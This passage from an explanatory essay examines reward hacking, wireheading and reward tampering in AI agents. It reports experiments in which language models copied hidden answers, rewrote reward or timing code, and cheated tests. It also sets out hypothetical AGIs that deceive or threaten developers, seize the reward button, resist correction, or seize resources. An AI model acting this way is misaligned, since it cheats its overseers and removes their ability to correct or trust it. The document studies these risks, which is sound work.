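Shah also argued that training reinforces only behavior that leads to reward within a limited time, so an agent would learn to seek power only if doing so brought reward within that time. Byrnes replied that people plan well beyond their own experience of reward, citing his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. Byrnes mostly rejects training methods that deliberately keep an AI short-sighted because he thinks they would make it much less capable. Shah thought all this supports "this might happen" rather than "this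 is doomed". That seems fair, because the argument shows a pressure toward scheming but leaves open whether something could outweigh it.

The eighth objection is that companies already want to stop reward hacking. A commenter on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* leans toward thinking they will have to stop it, because agents that cheat may never reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes agrees that companies will remove cheating they can see. He worries about an agent that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, which could be very profitable in the meantime.

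### A button on the wall

The simplest way to reward an AGI for pleasing people would be to give someone a button to press when they are satisfied. Byrnes examines this plan in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He calls it terrible but expects that people will be tempted to try it.

Byrnes would let the AGI learn about the world first, then switch off its other drives and reset its value function to zero. The AGI would watch the reward button through a camera while someone pressed it a few times. Because the sight of the press always comes just before the reward, credit assignment should make the press attractive, much as a few doses of a drug can make a person want more. Byrnes doesn't think this would take millions of presses, since one delicious meal is enough to make someone plan to return to the restaurant.

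The developer could then give the AGI $100,000 to invest and promise to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the account. He would wait a year before pressing it so that his lawyers and accountants could look for crimes. The AGI doesn't care about the developer or the law, but it has a good reason to earn the money honestly if that is its best way to get the button pressed.

Doing the task may not stay the best way to earn reward. An AGI that can make a billion dollars might also be able to deceive the developer, threaten the developer's children, or take the reward button. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly notes that a hungry dog works harder for its trainer, unless it knows where to find some spilled food. An AGI that controlled the button would also have a reason to disempower anyone who might destroy it. Byrnes can't predict whether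 the AGI would force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. The AGI might instead want the reward signal itself, which is a separate problem.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a more careful version, which Byrnes quotes. The AI would want secret strings of numbers, and its keepers would hand them over one at a time and destroy the rest if it rebelled. The first string would give it 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have. If obedience gives it more than a 99% chance of getting the next string, and rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing everything, then obedience is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and rebellion is worth at most 0.98, so the AI obeys by a very small margin. Bostrom noted that the AI might reasonably doubt people would keep their promises, and a slightly larger doubt would reverse the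 result. Byrnes adds that nobody can simply install such precise preferences in an agent that learns its values.

Developers could also hide the button by pausing the AGI after it sent an email, rating the email, and restarting the AGI with the reward already in place, so that sending good emails would feel satisfying in itself. The pessimist in *Self-dialogue* replies that a clever AGI would still form a concept of how people will rate things, and that this concept would predict its rewards better than any other.

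Alex Turner disagrees that agents generally come to want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. He calls the button a "cognition-updater" because each press changes the AI's thinking, and he sees a desire for reward as only one possible outcome. The AI might come to value putting rubbish away and never care about the button. Turner and Byrnes could both be right about their own examples, because Byrnes deliberately makes the button easy to see and removes everything else the AGI might value.

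### Reward hacking in language models

The closest experiment to the button used large language models, which differ from a brain-like AGI. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to get approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers had built the vulnerable users into the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how often real users would reward manipulation, but it does show that a model can learn to misbehave only where doing so earns approval.

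*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks that could be completed by taking shortcuts. In one task, a model had to search a large log file for certain records, which took about eight steps when done as intended. OpenAI's o3 found a hidden file with the answers and copied them in two steps. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning.

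That comparison fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, but the two models differ in all of their later training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the evidence suggestive. Thaman also found that simple changes, such as removing access to the answer file, cut exploits by 88% without making the models less successful. In 72% of the exploits, the model openly justified the exploit in its written reasoning, often as ordinary problem-solving. These models took shortcuts openly, which is quite different from the scheming that Byrnes predicts.

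*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether models that learn to cheat on one task also cheat on others. Its training task let models earn reward by overriding the program that checked their answers. One of the trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then cheated on a separate set of programming problems by writing the answers to the visible tests into its code. Its cheating rate on those problems was 41%, up from 4% before any of this training. This method differed from the one in the training task, so the model had learned something more general than a single exploit. Part of the increase may come from an earlier stage in which the model learned from examples, because cheating also rose after that stage.

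*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed loopholes in text-based games and found that telling five recent models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder, and when they could remember earlier games, those that had cheated once tended to do it again. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that using lie detectors in training can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

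In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes warns against reading too much into the misbehaviour of chatbots. He notes that models in everyday use aren't receiving rewards, so a lie told to a user is reward hacking only if similar lies earned reward in training. He also doesn't find the good behaviour of most chatbots reassuring, because training on human ratings adds little to their abilities and developers limit how far it can change them. A model trained without that limit might just repeat the word "bean", whereas a brain-like AGI with the same faulty reward could make a plan to exploit it.

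### Sweeteners and contraception

People have long exploited their own reward functions. A sweet taste is rewarding, probably because sweet foods gave our ancestors energy, and artificial sweeteners provide the taste with little or none of the energy. Sex is rewarding too, and contraception lets people enjoy it without having children. Knowing why these drives evolved doesn't make people want more calories or more descendants.

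Saccharin and contraception are good evidence that intelligent agents can invent ways to separate a reward from the thing it used to accompany. Natural selection could not have prepared for either, and a programmer can't list everything an AGI might invent. But evolution had no intentions, and it needs many generations to correct a problem that a programmer could notice and fix within a day. Evolution also doesn't supervise anyone, so nobody has to hide contraception from it, and these examples therefore don't support the claim that gaming leads to scheming. Many couples also use contraception because they want to look after the children they already have, so they aren't chasing one reward at the expense of everything else.

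People sometimes reject an innate reward. As Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design*, many avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicts, and some addicts take naltrexone to block the reward from opioids. He counts this as goal misgeneralization, because learned values have overridden the reward function. Rejecting a reward this way is usually good for the person, but an AGI's programmer would have to worry that the agent could edit its reward function to suit itself.

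## Would an agent that understands its reward circuit want the reward signal itself?

Pressing a reward button closes a circuit that writes a number into the AGI's memory for the learning algorithm to read. An AGI that understood this could ignore the button and write the number itself. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. Better reward code wouldn't obviously help, because a wireheading agent gets its reward without meeting any of the code's conditions.

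Researchers who disagree about whether an agent would wirehead tend to have different kinds of agent in mind. If an agent picks the plan it predicts will bring the most reward, it will tamper with its reward signal as soon as it predicts that tampering will bring more reward than any other plan. If it instead picks plans based on what earlier rewards taught it to value, it may know exactly how to tamper without wanting to.

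### A box over the sensors

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an agent that chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward. They modelled it on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and could never run on a real computer. They gave its environment a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. At each step the agent acts on the world and also writes a program for the box. The box runs this program on the world's output and passes the result to the agent. Reward is one of the agent's inputs and ranges from 0 to 1, so the agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever.

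At first the agent isn't sure that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent would earn honestly if it does. An agent that tries the box expects at least p per step. An agent that doesn't try it expects at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), because honest work can't earn more than 1 even in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

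p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work switches to wireheading by the time p passes two thirds. If it gets 0.9, it may not switch until p is about 0.91. Higher rewards for honest work can therefore delay wireheading but not prevent it, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the confidence at which it switches.

Ring and Orseau argue that goals other than reward lead to the same behaviour. An agent that wants to observe a particular result will fake the observations if that is quicker than bringing the result about. An agent that wants to predict its inputs will have the box send something predictable. Of the four agents they consider, only the one that wants to learn about its environment mostly leaves the box alone, because fake inputs teach it nothing. The problem comes from defining a goal in terms of what reaches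 the agent's sensors. But Ring and Orseau build each goal into the agent from the start, so they show what an agent that wants reward would do and leave open whether training would produce one.

### The number on the box or the number on the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. If people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. Cohen et al. argue that no observation could refute this conclusion.

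Cohen and Hutter give an example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and a camera shows the number to the agent as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent doesn't know which of them to maximize. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the box when the box displays 0.6. The agent receives a reward of 1, so it learns that its reward matches the number the camera sees, and from then on it tries to make the camera see a 1.

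The CoinRun agent similarly couldn't tell whether the coin or the wall earned the reward, but moving the coin would have shown it the right answer. The agent here gets its reward through the camera, so any experiment that separates the two explanations will favour the camera, and more experience will make the problem worse.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must think of the camera explanation and have no strong initial bias against it. Cohen and his co-authors expect anything that forms hypotheses as well as a person does to think of it. The agent must also consider the answer worth knowing and be able to get it easily. Cohen concedes that some agents would be biased. An agent that has seen only chess boards would find "reward comes from winning" much simpler than "reward comes from a memory cell in a computer that simulates chess", since the second explanation requires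 a world beyond the board. He expects this protection to disappear once agents do useful work in the real world, because they will already have concepts of computers and memory.

### Judging the future by present standards

An agent that knows tampering would increase its reward could still decide against it. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that judges possible futures by the standard it has now, instead of predicting the output of whatever standard will be in place later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 on programs that can rewrite themselves. They write the change as a change in what the agent adds up. An ordinary reward maximizer tries to make this sum large:

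R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …

Each s is a future situation, and each θ is the reward code that will be running then. Dewey's agent replaces every θ with θ₀, the code running now.

Suppose the present code gives a reward of 1 for each delivered diamond. The agent could deliver five diamonds, or it could rewrite the code to give a reward of 100 for doing nothing. An ordinary reward maximizer scores these plans 5 and 100, while Dewey's agent uses the present code to score them 5 and 0, because the second plan delivers no diamonds. LeCun's hard-wired cost module, which can score situations that the agent only imagines, comes close to this design.

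Everitt and colleagues worked through the idea on paper, using a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings determine whether a rock and a diamond each earn +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a setting by stepping on its tile. The user wants diamonds, but the settings start out wrong and reward rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. An agent that maximizes its reward signal sets both to +1 and delivers rocks and diamonds alike. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward settings leaves the tiles alone, but it also avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.

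Preventing wireheading this way thus gives the agent a reason to resist correction, as the cancer-curing AGI did when its programmer opened her laptop. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent that plans as if it would always act on its present code, even though the code may change. It expects to gain nothing from avoiding the user or changing the settings, so the user corrects it and it delivers diamonds. But this agent has to plan on a false assumption about its own future, which may be easy to arrange in a simple learning algorithm and much harder in an AGI whose world-model includes the people who maintain it.

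These results also assume that the reward code affects the world only through the agent's actions, gives the agent no information about how the world works, and scores the state of the world rather than the code itself. Each assumption could fail. For example, an agent might rewrite its reward code to convince someone that it will cooperate, or to learn something from the user's reaction.

Present standards offer less protection against faked inputs. In another version of the grid world, the agent can stick little pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If the present code counts diamonds in the camera's view, it will count the pictures too. Bill Hibbard's solution, defended in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, is to score the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. An agent that stuck the pictures on its own lens would know that they weren't diamonds.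 This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself. The harder part for a brain-like AGI would be getting the reward code to find the diamonds in an unlabelled world-model.

### What the agent was thinking about

Alex Turner thinks most reinforcement learning wouldn't produce an agent that mainly wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he imagines an AI that collects rubbish and is trained by a person pressing a button. Each press strengthens certain thoughts, such as "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". Later the AI learns how the button works and considers pressing it. It can predict that a press would strengthen its tendency to press again. But training has never strengthened a thought about getting reinforcement, so the prediction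 gives the AI no reason to press.

Turner supports this with a comparison to drugs. A person can foresee that a drug would change what he wants, and avoid it for that reason. If reward always became a learner's goal, his learning algorithm could instead force him to become an addict. Turner also quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who thinks the AI might take control of the button even if it doesn't want reward, to stop anyone from changing its values.

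*When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. That seems right for at least some of them, since a program that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward is designed to pursue reward.

Cohen raises a different objection, using the example of an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. The agent can do well only if it notices what produces reward in each new game and then pursues it. An agent that had learned this strategy might use it elsewhere too. Turner's defenders reply that people also play unfamiliar games well by working out what counts as success, and that someone can chase a high score without wanting dopamine. Cohen answers that if an agent measures success by reward, chasing success and chasing reward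 are the same behaviour. The games alone can't show whether the agent wants the score or the reward signal, because the two always rise together in them.

Byrnes takes a position in between, which he illustrates with cocaine. He has never taken it and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels mostly neutral when he imagines taking it. He thinks his world-model contains this knowledge but his valence assessor has learned almost nothing from it, because credit assignment responds strongly to first-hand experience and hardly at all to hearsay. An AGI could similarly predict that tampering would bring an enormous reward and still give the plan a low rating.

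He does expect some desire for the signal. An AGI with a "weak wireheading drive" wants more reward, other things being equal, and an AGI with a "strong" one would do anything to get it. He roughly equates the weak drive with wanting to feel good, which nearly everyone does. He thinks the strong drive is trivial to avoid, because credit assignment only has to attach value to something else once. That follows from his definition, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that values the signal a thousand times as much as anything else would behave almost as badly as one that values nothing else.

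The weak drive is harder to remove. Byrnes has a vague idea of using interpretability tools to find the concept of reward in the world-model and disconnect it from the assessors. A reader suggested keeping the reward signal out of the world-model's inputs, so the AGI would have no direct experience of it. The reader admitted this would work only until the AGI learned to inspect its own memory.

### A pastry that always pays and one that sometimes doesn't

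A small calculation shows how both sides could be right. It is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real system. An agent eats pastries and estimates value as

V = w_pastry × pastry + w_signal × signal

Here "pastry" is 1 when the agent is eating a pastry, and "signal" is 1 when it thinks "my reward signal is firing". The agent learns by the same rule as in the coin game, with a learning rate of 0.1.

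Suppose every pastry brings a reward of 1, and the agent eats a great many before it learns that it has a reward circuit. Its pastry weight settles at 1. Then it forms a concept of its reward signal, which is active with every pastry from then on. The new concept's weight starts at 0, so the agent predicts 1 + 0, receives 1, and has no error to learn from. The weight stays at 0 however many more pastries it eats, and the agent assigns a value of 0 to the thought of setting off the signal without a pastry. This agent understands its reward circuit and doesn't want to trigger it, much as Turner predicts. This is another case of blocking, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers".

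Now suppose only 8 pastries in 10 bring a reward, in random order. The pastry's weight stays near 0.8 while the agent knows nothing about the circuit. Once the agent forms the concept of its signal, that concept is active for every pastry that brings a reward and for no others. The next rewarded pastry produces an error of 0.2, so the weights rise to 0.82 for the pastry and 0.02 for the signal. If the one after that brings no reward, the pastry's weight falls to about 0.74 and the signal's doesn't change. The only weights that predict every outcome correctly are 0 for the pastry and 1 for the signal. After 300 pastries, the weights average about 0.05 and 0.94. The agent now likes the thought of firing its signal with no pastry far more than the thought of a pastry that doesn't fire it.

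The contrast depends on some assumptions. In the first case, the agent had to learn about pastries before it learned about its signal. If it had known about both from the beginning, each weight would have ended at 0.5, as in the coin game. In the second case, the thought about the signal has to arrive in time to receive credit. Byrnes gives the example of being punched in the back while thinking about a television show. He believes his attention mostly moves to the pain before credit assignment, since otherwise he would come to associate the show with back pain. A thought about reward might likewise arrive before credit assignment.

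The second case also assumes that nothing else separates good pastries from duds. If the duds are stale and the agent already has a concept of freshness, freshness will have a weight of 1 and the signal will gain nothing. Now suppose an AGI's human supervisors reward honesty but make mistakes, so that honest statements earn a reward only 8 times in 10. The AGI's concept of honesty would predict the reward imperfectly, as the pastry does, and the signal could gain credit. To prevent this, the reward has to closely track something else in the world, and the AGI has to understand that thing well enough to predict the reward from it.

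The first agent could also eventually come to want the signal itself. If it set off the signal once without a pastry, it would predict 0 and receive 1, and the signal's weight would rise to 0.1. With enough repetitions, the signal's weight would approach 1 and the pastry's would fall toward 0. So the agent keeps its taste for pastries only if it never sets off the signal without one. Cohen's agent would try this, because it is unsure what it should maximize and would lose little by testing. Turner's agent isn't looking for its true goal, so it has no reason to run the test. An AGI might still run it out of curiosity about its own workings.

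### The cost of an accurate value function

In Byrnes's view, a value function that predicted reward perfectly would rate tampering as excellent, because tampering really would bring the most reward. If the value function rates tampering badly, it must be inaccurate, which makes it misaligned by definition. Developers can't escape this dilemma by preventing the reward from shaping the values, because the values start out random. They want learning to bring the values most of the way to the reward function and then stop.

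The dilemma is less troubling once we distinguish the reward function's code from the reward signal. In the diamond example, the current code gives the tampering plan 0, but the signal after tampering would be 100. A value function that gives the plan 0 mispredicts the signal but matches the code the programmer wrote. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski compares this to the philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Dewey's agent uses its reward function to judge the future, whereas an ordinary reward maximizer seeks a large output from whatever occupies the reward function's place.

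Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be closer to Dewey's agent, because its assessors and steering subsystem evaluate each plan by their current settings. But Dewey's agent has a fixed standard, while the reward signal keeps changing a brain-like AGI's settings. The signal matches the original code's output only while the AGI leaves the circuit alone. If it tampers even once, credit assignment will follow the altered signal. Faked inputs are worse, because even the unaltered code would reward them. Developers might try to block the updates that would teach the AGI to like tampering, but they would then be deliberately preserving an error in its value function.

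### Rats, patients and drug users

James Olds and Peter Milner published the original experiments in 1954. They put electrodes in rats' brains and found that the rats would press a lever to stimulate certain regions. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep. Byrnes describes a rat that keeps pressing the lever for 24 hours, until it collapses from exhaustion.

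The experimenters built the circuit, and the rats didn't work out what the wire was for. Each rat had to press the lever before it could learn what the lever did. The experiments therefore show what happens to an animal after it has started wireheading, but they don't show that an animal that understood the wire would choose to start.

People can understand what the device does. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator away from her, then demanded it back. She seems to have had a very powerful drive to wirehead while still valuing other things.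 As with the rats, the craving came after she had used the device.

Data on drug use cover many more people. In 1994, James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler used a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate that about 23% of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent on it, compared with 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol. Most people who try these drugs therefore don't organise their lives around them, although people who choose to try heroin may not be typical. A drug is also a poor substitute for control over a reward signal. It wears off, costs money and often makes the user ill, whereas an AGI that could write to its own memory might set any reward it liked at any time.

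People who stay away from such drugs, and addicts who take naltrexone, judge a future of addiction by what they care about now, as Dewey's agent would. To explain this kind of behaviour, de Font Reaulx proposed in a 2026 talk that biological reward signals are evidence about a deeper quantity, which he calls basic value, roughly as light on the retina is evidence about distance. On this view, the mind tries to increase basic value rather than the signal, and wireheading would raise only the signal. The proposal fits people who refuse drugs better than it fits the woman with the stimulator, who knew where her reward came from and wanted it anyway.

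Ainslie (2024) argues that reward works the same way in addictions as in adaptive choices, and that the two differ only in their course over time. If so, wireheading needs no special mechanism. An AGI could start to prefer its own reward signal through the same learning that led it to prefer useful work.

Cohen doubts that we can infer much about AI from human restraint. He thinks people have many desires that didn't come from reinforcement, such as the attraction teenagers feel before their first romantic contact. He also suspects that evolution gave us instincts against cheating our own rewards, such as disgust at chewing food and spitting it out when full. An AGI without those instincts might find wireheading more tempting than people do. Byrnes would put such instincts in the steering subsystem, so a designer might be able to copy them, but nobody has identified the circuits.

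Language models have had chances to tamper too. Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although no earlier task had taught it to do so. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when told to make a program run faster, had altered the timing code to make the program seem fast.

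So a model can learn to interfere with its own grading when it has the means, as the models in *Countdown-Code* also did. It is harder to tell what the model wants. A model that alters a timer may have learned to value passing tests, or may be repeating the kind of trick that worked before, and neither is the same as valuing the number that its training algorithm reads. These models were also given the relevant files, so the experiments didn't test whether a model would go looking for its reward circuit.

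### Would a wireheading agent sit still?

Byrnes thinks an AGI couldn't plan anything while its valence was stuck at a very high level, much like a person in the middle of an intense high. Valence determines which thoughts persist, and every thought would seem wonderful. The AGI could still be dangerous, because it would have to plan its wireheading beforehand, with its abilities intact. It might first find the idea attractive, then realise that people would notice, shut it down and repair the fault. A better plan would deal with those people first, perhaps by seizing the power grid or building a second AI as a guard.

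Secret preparation could greatly increase the total reward a wireheading AGI expects. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets a reward of 1 per day, with a 10% chance each day that people discover and stop it. It can expect about ten days of reward. If it first spent twenty days on secret preparations that cut the daily risk to 0.1%, it could expect about a thousand. Limiting the size of the reward wouldn't remove this incentive, because the AGI would still want the reward to last.

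Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion without assuming that wireheading destroys the ability to think. Their reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its inputs alone, so it still sees what is happening around it. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. The original agent gets a reward of 1 for every step on which its code survives, so it maximizes reward by staying unmodified and behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival.

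Cohen and Hutter draw the most extreme conclusion, that such an agent would compete with us for all the energy on Earth. Their agent wants its camera to see a 1 forever. It can never be completely certain that this will happen, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that this would leave people without enough energy to grow food. Cohen and colleagues also have to assume that a sufficiently advanced agent could gain that much power and would beat people in a direct contest.

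The conclusion also depends on how far ahead the agent cares about reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, reward fifty days away counts for about half a percent as much as reward today, and a fortress that takes years to build would be worth almost nothing. Cohen and his co-authors discuss short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about that approach too. Short-sightedness would be a serious limitation in an AGI that people wanted for projects lasting months. The strength of the desire also matters, since an AGI with a weak wireheading drive and many other values might resist the signal for the same reasons that people resist drugs, or might enjoy it occasionally without going to extremes to defend it.

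Wireheading would probably do the least damage if it happened early, in an AGI that discovered by accident how to trigger its own reward signal and was still too weak to protect its access. Its developers would see that it had stopped doing its tasks and would block that access. But this wouldn't immediately erase what the AGI had learned. Having triggered the signal many times, it would still value it highly, and it would become more capable while still wanting it.

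## Can the reward depend on what the agent is thinking?

A supervisor who sees only what an AGI does will miss some of its lies. If a program could also read the AGI's thoughts, the reward code could penalise a lie that no person would notice. Byrnes calls such rewards non-behaviourist. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he notes that they are rare in textbooks but thinks the human brain relies on them heavily. He calls them "our only hope" in *The technical alignment problem*.

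In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the reward does not depend on the agent's thoughts. A task is usually described as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the agent gets incomplete observations of it and chooses an action a, and the reward is a function R(s, a). The agent's beliefs and plans are not part of s, so a sincere action and an identical insincere one earn the same reward. A designer could add the contents of the agent's memory to s, but would still have to write an R that could interpret them.

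### A reward for being surprised

Engineers already use one non-behaviourist reward, which is curiosity. A simple version rewards the agent in proportion to the squared error of its own prediction:

r = η(x − x̂)²

Here x is what the agent observes, x̂ is what its world-model predicted, and η is a positive number that the designer chooses.

Suppose η is 0.01, and an agent earns a reward of 1 when it enters a room with a brightness of 10 after predicting 0. If its prediction moves halfway to the truth each time, the second visit earns 0.25 and the third about 0.06. The room becomes boring, and unexplored rooms become more attractive. A newcomer would still earn 1 in the same room, because the reward depends on the prediction x̂, which exists only inside the agent.

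Rewarding curiosity helps when other rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get a long series of moves right before scoring any points, so an agent that learns only from points has almost nothing to learn from. Byrnes cites the game in *Two subsystems* as part of the case for curiosity, and assumes that an AGI that starts out knowing nothing will also need a curiosity drive.

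The formula rewards any surprise, useful or not. If a lamp flickers at random between 0 and 10, the best prediction is 5, and the agent earns 0.25 at every step it watches. Byrnes worries that a curious AGI might spend forever finding patterns in clouds and ignore people and technology. He suspects the AGI would also need an innate tendency to pay attention to things like human faces and speech, at least early in training.

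A reward for curiosity depends on the agent's thoughts, but it gives the agent no reason to care about people. A weak agent that stares at a lamp only wastes time, but Byrnes imagines a capable AGI so curious about the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them.

Byrnes therefore proposes switching off the curiosity drive once the AGI knows enough about the world and itself. An AGI that wants to invent a better solar cell will still look for surprising results, because it has learned that they help. He thinks removing the drive should eventually make the AGI more capable, which would give developers a commercial reason to do it.

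If the developers switch off the curiosity reward too early, the AGI may never become competent, and if they wait too long, it may already be able to deceive them. Byrnes fears that they would have to find the right moment by trial and error, and says he has no great answer for how to do that safely. An AGI that already loved the digits of π would also keep wanting them for a while after the reward was switched off, unless it predicted curiosity reward separately and the code could set that prediction's weight to zero.

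### How a thought can bring its own reward

Byrnes thinks the brain also rewards thoughts in ways that are more useful for safety, using the thought assessors' scorecard, which he calls "ersatz interpretability". The scorecard covers only a limited set of questions fixed in advance by evolution, whereas real interpretability would let someone look at any part of a trained network and understand what it does and why.

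The steering subsystem uses these answers to calculate reward, so a thought can bring pleasure, as when someone understands a compliment late, or punishment. Someone who feels very sick can feel worse just from planning to eat cake. Byrnes thinks the drives behind morality, following norms and self-image work in a similar way. On his account, a shopkeeper who cheated a customer might feel bad about it that evening even though nobody noticed.

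An unpleasant feeling doesn't prove that the brain issued a punishment, since a low learned value could also make a thought unpleasant. But if there were no punishment, the temporal-difference rule should gradually remove the unpleasantness as the shopkeeper kept remembering what he did, just as it removed the fear of the hidden spider. Guilt that lasts for years therefore fits Byrnes's account better, but this evidence is indirect, and he has only sketched the circuits that might be responsible.

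In an AGI, the assessors could also help with debugging. If each drive had its own assessor, programmers could see which drive made a plan attractive even if they didn't understand the plan. For example, an AGI might like a way of brainstorming because it helps prove theorems, which helps debug code, which eventually satisfies some innate drive. The assessor for that drive would show the connection without anyone having to trace the steps.

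The programmers would still have to decide whether to trust the assessors. An assessor may predict that a plan almost certainly won't violate human norms only because it has learned the wrong idea of a violation. Byrnes points out that this is essentially the inner alignment problem again. The distinction between inner and outer alignment also becomes less clear, because an assessor's mistakes become mistakes in the reward once the reward code uses its output.

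### What engineers would have to build

An engineered version needs a concept that people can identify in the AGI's world-model, a detector that responds when the concept is active, and a rule that turns the detector's output into reward. Labelled videos or interpretability tools might help people identify the concept and build the detector.

The AGI that sold software earned an average reward of 0.8 from a subtle lie, because its supervisor rarely caught one. Suppose engineers replace the supervisor with a detector for the thought "I am deceiving this customer", which fires for 90% of subtle lies. With the same reward of 1 per sale and penalty of 10, a subtle lie now earns 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 on average. The penalty can also arrive while the AGI is still planning the lie.

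The detector also has to avoid false alarms. If it fired for one honest sale in five, honest selling would earn 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 on average, and the AGI would learn to avoid selling altogether.

An AGI would probably need several detectors, and Byrnes warns against simply adding up their outputs. Suppose a plan scores −5 for honesty, −5 for keeping people in control and 100 for reducing global warming. The total is 90, so the AGI would go ahead. Byrnes would prefer a rule with strongly diminishing returns, or one that sets a minimum for each score. For example, if no score could count for more than 1, the same plan would get −9. He says he doesn't know much about how to choose the details.

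### Features as rewards

The closest experiments use language models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and marked the false claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that read a model's internal activity, to predict Gemini's judgments.

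When a probe flagged a claim during training, Gemma had to write a reply that maintained, retracted or corrected it. Another probe estimated the probability that a retraction or correction had dealt with the problem. The reward was this probability multiplied by scores for the reply's legibility and relevance, so a garbled reply would get a low reward even if the probe's estimate was high.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting the replies into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves. To get these results, the system wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one.

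An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted replies did about as well as the trained model without inserted replies, a reduction of 31%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a detector rather than from using it as a reward. The detector caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model still handled 42% of the detected claims badly.

The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't simply become more cautious. Calculating the reward for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so its systematic errors could have affected both. The researchers checked for this by auditing results by hand.

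A more important limitation is that the experiment didn't test what happens when a model is rewarded for its own thoughts. During training, the reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could affect its reward only through what it wrote. In Byrnes's terms this is still a behaviourist reward, because two models that wrote the same reply for different reasons would get the same reward. The experiment does show that a model's internal features can be used to judge a text usefully and with little compute.

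Some other methods do use signals from inside the learning model. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, Reinforcement Learning from Internal Feedback, which needs no external reward. A model trained this way might learn to produce the signal without getting better at the task.

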